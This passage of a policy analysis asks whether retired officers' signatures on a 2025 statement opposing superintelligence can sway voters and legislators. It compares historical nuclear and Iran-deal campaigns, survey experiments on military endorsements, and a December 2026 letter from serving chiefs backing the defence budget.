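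The four men and their allies had a better chance of influencing the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. Kissinger and Shultz joined three other former Republican secretaries of state in urging ratification of New START. Seven former commanders of America's strategic nuclear forces, including Butler, also wrote in support, and Mike Mullen, then the serving chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for it. In December 2010 the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. It would have failed without the 13 Republicans who voted for it.

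Some of those senators may have followed the former secretaries of state, but Obama had also promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. The four former officials had helped prepare for that bargain too. "How to Protect our Nuclear Deterrent", which they published in January 2010, argued for investment in the weapons laboratories. Republicans could therefore support the treaty without appearing to accept abolition, and some opponents of the treaty quoted the article when they demanded more money.

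The campaign had little further influence. The Senate never ratified the test ban, American short-range nuclear bombs stayed in Europe, and the Obama administration began a costly programme to replace the country's missiles, submarines and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Kissinger himself rejected nuclear abolition as a model for AI in his 2023 essay.

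### The rival letters on Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Congress had until 17 September to vote on whether to disapprove the deal. On 11 August, 36 retired American generals and admirals released a letter supporting the deal (Anchorage Daily News, *Retired generals and admirals back Iran nuclear deal*, 2015). The first signatory was James Cartwright, who later sat on the panel at the launch of Danzig's report.

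Cartwright, Hoar and colleagues (2015), in *The Iran Deal Benefits U.S. National Security*, argued that the deal relied on inspections and penalties instead of trust. They thought military action would be less effective, and that if force became necessary, America would get more foreign support if it had tried diplomacy first. They also quoted General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who had said he preferred a diplomatic solution.

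Leon Edney, a retired admiral, read the letter and thought it "very weak". He emailed friends from the Navy and Marines, who forwarded his message, and on 26 August nearly 200 retired officers sent Congress a letter opposing the deal. They warned that Iran would become "far more dangerous", according to The Washington Post's *Retired generals and admirals urge Congress to reject Iran nuclear deal* (2015). They also objected that the deal was unverifiable and would release an estimated $150 billion to Iran. Within two days the letter had more than 200 signatures, according to Johnson's *More Than 200 Retired Military Leaders Push Congress to Reject Iran Deal* (2015).

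Each side used its list of signatories to claim that military opinion favoured it. In The Hill, Barry Blechman, a defence analyst who supported the deal, cited the 36 officers along with 100 former ambassadors and 29 scientists (Blechman, in *Op-ed by Barry Blechman in The Hill on Iran deal*). Opponents replied that they had more signatories, with higher ranks. The Jewish Press (2015) pointed out that 22 four-star generals and admirals had signed the opponents' letter. Only four had signed the supporters' letter.

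The Iran deal survived, although fewer retired officers supported it than opposed it. Opponents needed 60 votes in the Senate to pass a motion of disapproval, but 42 senators blocked it, according to the Council for Livable World's *Letter to Senate Democratic Caucus on Iran Deal & McConnell's Grandstanding* (2015). Every Republican opposed the deal, and all but four Democrats supported it. When Edney's letter arrived, 29 of the 34 senators needed to protect a presidential veto had already declared their support for the deal. Because the vote followed party lines so closely, both letters probably had little effect.

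Edney did not expect his letter to "sway anything". He mainly wanted to correct the impression that generals and admirals supported the agreement, and he succeeded, because after 26 August nobody could credibly claim that retired officers as a group were for or against it. Donald Trump, the new president, withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and his opposition mattered far more than any letter.

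### When former officials had influence

Four conditions help to explain why the 2007 campaign did better than the others:

| Condition | 1996 statements | 2007 article | 2015 letters | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct experience of the technology | Yes, as nuclear commanders | Yes, mostly in nuclear policy | Some signatories | None with superintelligence |
| Prominent officials from both parties | Officers with no stated party | Two Republicans and two Democrats | Officers on both sides of a party fight | Partly |
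| A specific request | Yes, but no vote was due | Eight steps, then a treaty vote | Yes, on a pending vote | A ban with no mechanism |
| A receptive government | No | Yes, from 2009 | The president, but not the majority in Congress | Not in Washington |

Three precedents are too few to measure how much each condition contributed, but they show that direct experience was not enough. Butler had more of it than Shultz or Nunn. Their experience got Butler headlines and Goodpaster a Senate hearing, but the government kept its policy.

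None of the security signatories of the 2025 statement has commanded or operated a superintelligent system, because none exists. Mullen knows how nuclear command works, and Beall worked on military AI when it was much less capable. Butler's closest counterparts are former employees of the leading AI laboratories, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, and they have worked only with weaker systems. Perle's objection to the generals therefore applies even more strongly to Mullen and Rice if they say nobody could control a superintelligence.

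Support from both parties would matter a good deal if the United States negotiated a treaty on superintelligence, because the Senate would again need a two-thirds majority to approve it. Mullen served presidents of both parties, Beall worked at the Pentagon during Trump's first term, and Rice and Wolfsthal served Democrats. None of the best-known security signatories is a former Republican secretary of state or defense, so they have nobody quite like Shultz to reassure doubtful senators.

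With New START, former officials had a text to defend and senators had a date to vote. The 2025 statement comes with neither. Alex Sobel's bill in Britain could give Browne something similar. In Washington, a bill to fund verification research would be a more modest test, and Mullen could support it without having to defend every measure that a full ban might need. Even so, a specific request may not achieve much, since both Iran letters contained one and neither seems to have changed many votes.

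The most serious problem for the 2025 signatories is that the government is not receptive. The 2007 authors also faced this problem, since George W. Bush was president when their article appeared and he did not adopt its goal. They kept writing for two years until a candidate who already leaned toward their goal took office. If the security signatories follow that example, they may have more influence on the candidates for the 2028 election than on the present administration.

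Opponents of the race should also expect an opposing letter. Edney gathered nearly 200 names within days, and retired officers who want America to stay ahead of China could probably do the same. Journalists would then report that the generals were divided, as they did in 2015, and Mullen's signature would count for less. Supporters of the race have little need for such a letter, though, while the president agrees with them.

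## What surveys show about the influence of retired officers

Mike Mullen's signature on the 2025 Statement could influence voters directly, if they trust a retired admiral on AI, and indirectly, by making politicians less afraid to oppose the race. Researchers have tested direct influence in experiments on war, elections and climate change. Military voices usually moved opinion by a few points overall and by more in particular groups.

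### Trust in the armed forces and in veterans

Americans trust the military more than almost any other institution. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,001 adults, 61% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in it. Only small business ranked higher, at 67%. The presidency got 27%, large technology companies 20% and Congress 9%. An admiral who argued with a technology executive about AI would therefore start with much more public trust, though his advantage would be smaller than it once was. Confidence in the military was 82% in 2009 and 72% in 2020.

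Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* finds that confidence in the military is now 46 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. In 2023, 68% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats had confidence in the military, according to Navy Times' *Poll says confidence in US military lowest in 25 years* (2023), and in 2024 Gallup found hardly any difference between the parties. The national figure has barely changed since 2024 because Republican gains have cancelled out Democratic losses.

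Gallup concludes that confidence in institutions now varies with who holds political power. If so, Republicans trust the military partly because Donald Trump commands it. That trust may not extend to an admiral who retired under Barack Obama and wants to prohibit a race that Trump says America must win.

Retired officers may be more popular with Democrats than the institution they left. The same June poll asked about veterans, and Maese (2026), in *Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders*, reports a party gap half as wide:

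| Share with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence | In the military | In veterans |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 61% | 70% |
| Republicans | 88% | 84% |
| Independents | 61% | 69% |
| Democrats | 42% | 61% |

These figures are an imperfect guide to Mullen's standing, because someone asked about veterans may well think of a relative who served rather than a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They are no guide to the standing of Susan Rice, Des Browne or Jon Wolfsthal, who were civilians. Only 45% of adults under 35 have a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, compared with 72% of those aged 55 and over, so Mullen's name would probably help a campaign less with younger people than with older people.

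### How an elite cue works

Few people have time to study whether a superintelligence could resist a shutdown. Many will adopt the view of a public figure they trust, whose signal political scientists call an elite cue. Officers have some advantages as a source of these cues. People assume that officers understand threats to the country, and 78% of Americans in a 2025 survey that Maese cites said veterans put the country's interests ahead of personal or partisan ones. An officer's call for restraint is also surprising, whereas people expect a peace campaigner to oppose a powerful new technology and learn little when one does.

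Politicians can use the support of retired officers to protect themselves against the charge of being weak on defence. *Military Campaigns* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver, 2012), a CNAS study, describes how this helped Bill Clinton in 1992. Opponents were attacking him for avoiding service in Vietnam when William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, endorsed him along with some 21 other retired generals and admirals. In 2008 Richard Danzig, who later wrote *Technology Roulette*, recruited retired officers for Obama, who was running against a war hero. Danzig compared the practice to an arms race, in which disarming alone is risky. A senator who supported a ban on superintelligence could use Mullen's signature in the same way, even if it changed no voter's mind.

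Party loyalty limits which messages can shift public opinion. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) describes nine survey experiments on subjects including climate change, the use of force and the rise of China. On some issues, every message could shift opinion, even one from an expert on the other side. On the most polarised issues, only messages attributed to a party had any effect.

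Superintelligence was probably closer to the first kind of issue in October 2025, when Rice and Steve Bannon signed the same statement. Since then, Trump has named a national programme "Super Intelligence". If Republican voters come to see restraint as opposition to the president, Mullen's rank will influence them much less.

### Generals and support for war

The largest body of evidence concerns military action abroad. For *Listening to the Generals*, Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2013) surveyed 5,500 American adults in the summer of 2012 and compared people who had heard senior officers' views on an intervention with people who had not. CNAS (2013), which published the study, reports that senior officers' opposition reduced public support for using force by 7 percentage points, while their support increased it by 3. Republicans responded most strongly.

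Opposition from officers therefore had more than twice the effect of their support. By these figures, if half the public would otherwise favour an intervention, support would fall to 43% when the generals opposed it and rise to 53% when they backed it. One likely reason is that people already expect generals to back a military operation, so their agreement adds little.

Golby, Feaver and Dropp later drew on nearly 12,000 interviews for *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (2018), which concludes that senior officers can "nudge" public attitudes under certain conditions. According to Motta, Ralston and Spindel's *A call to arms for climate change?* (2021), the officers did this largely by changing how legitimate the mission seemed.

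Mullen's signature resembles an opposition cue because he opposes a project that his government supports, so the 7-point figure is the more relevant one. It is probably too high for him, though, because he has never worked on superintelligence and building it would not be the navy's job. A general who doubts that an invasion will work, by contrast, is speaking about his own profession and about an operation his successors would have to carry out.

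### Veterans' endorsements in the 2012 election

*Military Campaigns* tested whether military endorsements win votes. During the presidential race between Obama and Mitt Romney, the researchers randomly divided 2,517 registered voters into three groups of about 840. One group answered how they would vote. Before answering, the second group read that, according to recent reports, most members of the military and veterans supported Obama, and the third group read the same about Romney.

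| What voters read first | Obama, all voters | Obama, independents | Romney, all voters | Romney, independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the military | 45% | 32% | 41% | 42% |
| The military supports Obama | 48% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| The military supports Romney | 48% | 36% | 40% | 43% |

Among all voters, the endorsements made no statistically significant difference. Obama gained the same three points whichever candidate the military was said to favour, which suggests that the gain was due to chance. But independents who read that the military supported Obama were nine points more likely to choose him, and the rise was 14 points among those who did not follow foreign policy closely. This is what we would expect if voters use endorsements as a shortcut, since people who know less about a subject have more use for one.

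However, the effect fell to four points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers counted independents who leaned towards a candidate. Independents were about 12% of the sample, or roughly 100 people in each group, so the estimates are imprecise. Even a real nine-point shift among 12% of voters would change the national result by only about one point, though that could decide a close election.

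Romney gained almost nothing. Golby and colleagues suggest that voters already expected the military to prefer a Republican, so only the news about Obama was surprising. Veterans reacted against that news. Romney had the support of 50% of veterans who read nothing and 57% of those who read that most veterans supported Obama. Only 168 veterans read that version, so this too may be chance, but it suggests that people who know a group well may resent an outsider's claim about what it thinks.

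Voters in the experiment read that *most* of the military agreed, which is a much stronger claim than Mullen's signature supports. The researchers chose that wording because they thought very few retired generals were popular enough to influence people by name. Mullen left office in 2011, and many voters will not remember him.

### A soldier's article about climate change

Climate change is in some ways a closer comparison than war, because officers are not the main experts on it and many conservatives doubt the danger. In May 2019, Motta and colleagues had about 1,700 American adults each read one short article. In some versions the author was a climate scientist writing in *Scientific American*, and in others a soldier with ten years' service writing in *The Military Times*. The articles by both covered either environmental damage or threats to national security, such as flooded bases.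 A control group read about the history of baseball.

The soldier's article about national security had a large effect on the most conservative readers. In the researchers' model, 38% of them accepted that people are causing climate change, compared with 16% in the baseball group. The model also estimated that 31% considered warming very or extremely dangerous, compared with 19%, but this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Strong liberals hardly changed because most already agreed.

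None of the articles changed conservatives' support for policies such as limits on power-plant emissions. Motta and colleagues point out that the articles did not recommend any policy, and that people find it hard to connect a technical subject with their general political outlook.

They also deliberately chose an ordinary soldier. Both parties have used retired senior officers as spokespeople, so the public may be more likely to suspect a general of political ambition than a soldier. Mullen's high rank could therefore make him seem more expert but less impartial.

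Senior officers can still be effective. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland gave 1,850 people an appeal about climate change and attributed it to military officials, climate scientists, or leaders of one of the parties. The appeal could work better when it came from military leaders, but also when it came from Republican leaders. A Republican leader's warning, such as JD Vance's to AI companies about building Frankenstein, may therefore help opponents of the race as much as an admiral's signature.

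### What carries over to superintelligence

These results concern familiar subjects (war, elections and climate change), so applying them to superintelligence is an inference. The safest inference is that an unexpected messenger can get some sceptical people to take a danger seriously. The climate result suggests that they might do so without supporting a remedy. A conservative voter could learn that Mullen fears superintelligence, start to worry about it, and still want America to build it before China does. Unlike the soldier's article, the 2025 Statement names a policy, which might make it more persuasive on policy or easier to reject.

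There may also be fewer people left to persuade. In the poll released with the statement, 64% of respondents already wanted superintelligence delayed, much as the liberals in the climate experiment already held the view being presented to them. Mullen could still make these respondents care more about the issue, and politicians notice how strongly voters feel as well as which view they hold.

Experiments also tend to exaggerate effects. People in the climate experiment had to spend at least 20 seconds on the text, read only one side of the argument and answered questions straight afterwards. Outside a survey, a voter might glance at Mullen's name in a long list, hear Trump say the opposite that evening and forget both within days. A better test would show some people the statement with Mullen's name and others the same text with a computer scientist's name or no name. It would also include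 a reply from an officer who wants to win the race, and ask everyone about a ban again two weeks later.

Most of these studies cover only Americans, so they provide little evidence about Browne's influence in Britain. *Do Soldiers Get a Say?*, by Krebs, Ralston and colleagues, covers four democracies because researchers did not know whether soldiers' views affect non-Americans' support for military operations. Browne is also a civilian politician, and his readers are more likely to think of him as a former Labour minister than as a voice of the armed forces.

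### Being cited and changing a vote

Campaigners use the signatures mainly to show that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, as Andrea Miotti did in September 2026. Bannon's name makes the position safer for a Republican reader to hold, Rice's does the same for a Democrat, and Mullen's adds high military rank. A reader who took Tristan Harris's phrase about hundreds of national-security leaders literally would get the message that most of a trusted profession agrees, which is something like the cue in the 2012 election experiment.

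Politicians can also quote an official to support a view they already hold. Lord Fairfax wanted a ban before he quoted Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, in the House of Lords, so the quotation is evidence that he found McCallum useful but not that McCallum had persuaded him.

To show that Mullen changed a vote, someone would have to find a legislator who had opposed restrictions, changed position after the statement, and had no better reason to switch, such as party instructions or the July attack on Hugging Face. The 2015 letters on Iran fail a similar test, and New START comes closer to passing. The bills that Miotti listed alongside the signatures also fail, because Alex Sobel could have introduced his even if Mullen had never signed anything.

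Influence on legislators is also harder to detect than influence on voters, and surveys of the public don't measure it. A senator might meet with a campaigner because Mullen's name was on the letter, and never say so.

### Do such statements damage trust in the armed forces?

Some of the strongest objections to political statements by retired officers come from other officers. Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the troops in 2012 that generals and admirals remain connected to military service for life, and that using the title or uniform for partisan purposes can "erode the trust relationship". In July 2016, after the retired generals John Allen and Michael Flynn had spoken at the Democratic and Republican conventions, Dempsey wrote in a letter to *The Washington Post* that the public should not have to wonder where military leaders draw the line between military advice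 and political preference.

According to Golby and colleagues, Mullen had already objected after the 2008 election, while he was chairman, becoming the first prominent serving officer to call for an end to endorsements by retired senior officers.

Retired officers are private citizens, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Should military veterans endorse presidential candidates?* reports that very few voters distinguish them from serving officers. Campaigners want Mullen's name because people associate it with the armed forces, but the same association allows a political dispute to harm the armed forces' reputation.

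The evidence of harm is mixed. In the 2012 election experiment, 77% of voters had confidence in the military whether or not they had read about an endorsement. Those who had read about one were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to describe most service members with unflattering words such as "violent" or "racist". Democrats and independents who thought the military was political were nearly nine points less likely to have a great deal of confidence in it. But people who already distrust the military may be quicker to call it political, so this difference doesn't show which came first. Navy Times cites a survey in which both Republicans and Democrats said their low trust was partly due to perceived politicisation, though largely for different reasons.

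Danzig disagreed with Dempsey. He also had reservations about asking retired officers for endorsements, but he thought the effect was weak and had seen no loss of trust between political appointees and serving officers. The campaign had also gained useful advice from the officers it recruited. Golby and colleagues worried in their study of war that leaders would seek out supportive generals, but they did not want officers to stay silent. They recommended more oversight and testimony in Congress, where members can question an officer's reasoning. Mark Beall's appearance before the House committee in 2025 was close to this model, and the public learned far more from it than from a signature.

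A policy statement is also different from an endorsement, so Mullen did not break his own rule by signing the 2025 Statement. He and Dempsey objected to officers who help a candidate win, and the Statement supports no candidate or party. It also does not claim to speak for the armed forces, something Golby and colleagues consider always improper.

The distinction could become harder to maintain if the parties divide over AI. *McChrystal, Hayden join other flag officers to promote trust in American elections* (Kime, 2026) describes a September 2026 appeal by seven prominent retired generals urging voters to trust the election process. The appeal favoured nobody, but one of the seven, Stanley McChrystal, had publicly supported Kamala Harris in 2024, and some Republicans would read it with that in mind. Mullen would face the same problem if a presidential candidate adopted the ban in 2028 and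 quoted him in advertisements.

### The letter from twenty serving officers

Serving officers made a political appeal of their own on 3 December 2026, when the Joint Chiefs and the heads of the combatant commands, who direct American forces around the world, wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. They asked for "sufficient appropriations in accordance with the President's budget request". IANS's *Military chiefs back Trump budget in '80 Star Letter'* (2026) reports that 20 four-star officers signed the letter and that federal funding was due to expire eight days later. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, released the letter the same day and called it "Non-partisan. Just National Security."

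The officers cited China's rapid military growth and rivals' advances in cyber, space, missile and autonomous capabilities. Trump had demanded the full $1.5 trillion the day before. Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027* reports that the request includes $58.5 billion for AI and new command-and-control networks, and $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them.

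Their letter has advantages over the 2025 Statement because its signatories hold their posts now, know what their forces need and asked for something Congress had to vote on. It is also much closer to the cue that Golby, Feaver and Dropp tested, since it came from the country's senior military leaders as a group.

But their unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the signatories work for the president whose budget they were supporting, and his defence secretary publicised the result. Refusing to sign a letter that every colleague had signed would have been conspicuous. Mullen had no superior to please when he signed the 2025 Statement. If Dempsey is worried that the public will mistake political preference for military advice, a letter on official paper supporting the president's budget gives him more reason to worry than a retired admiral's name on an open letter.

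The two documents are compatible, as Beall's position shows, but voters who see only the headlines may conclude that serving commanders want more AI and a few retired ones want less. Republicans, who are most influenced by military leaders on questions of war, would then see 20 serving officers and a president disagreeing with Mullen.
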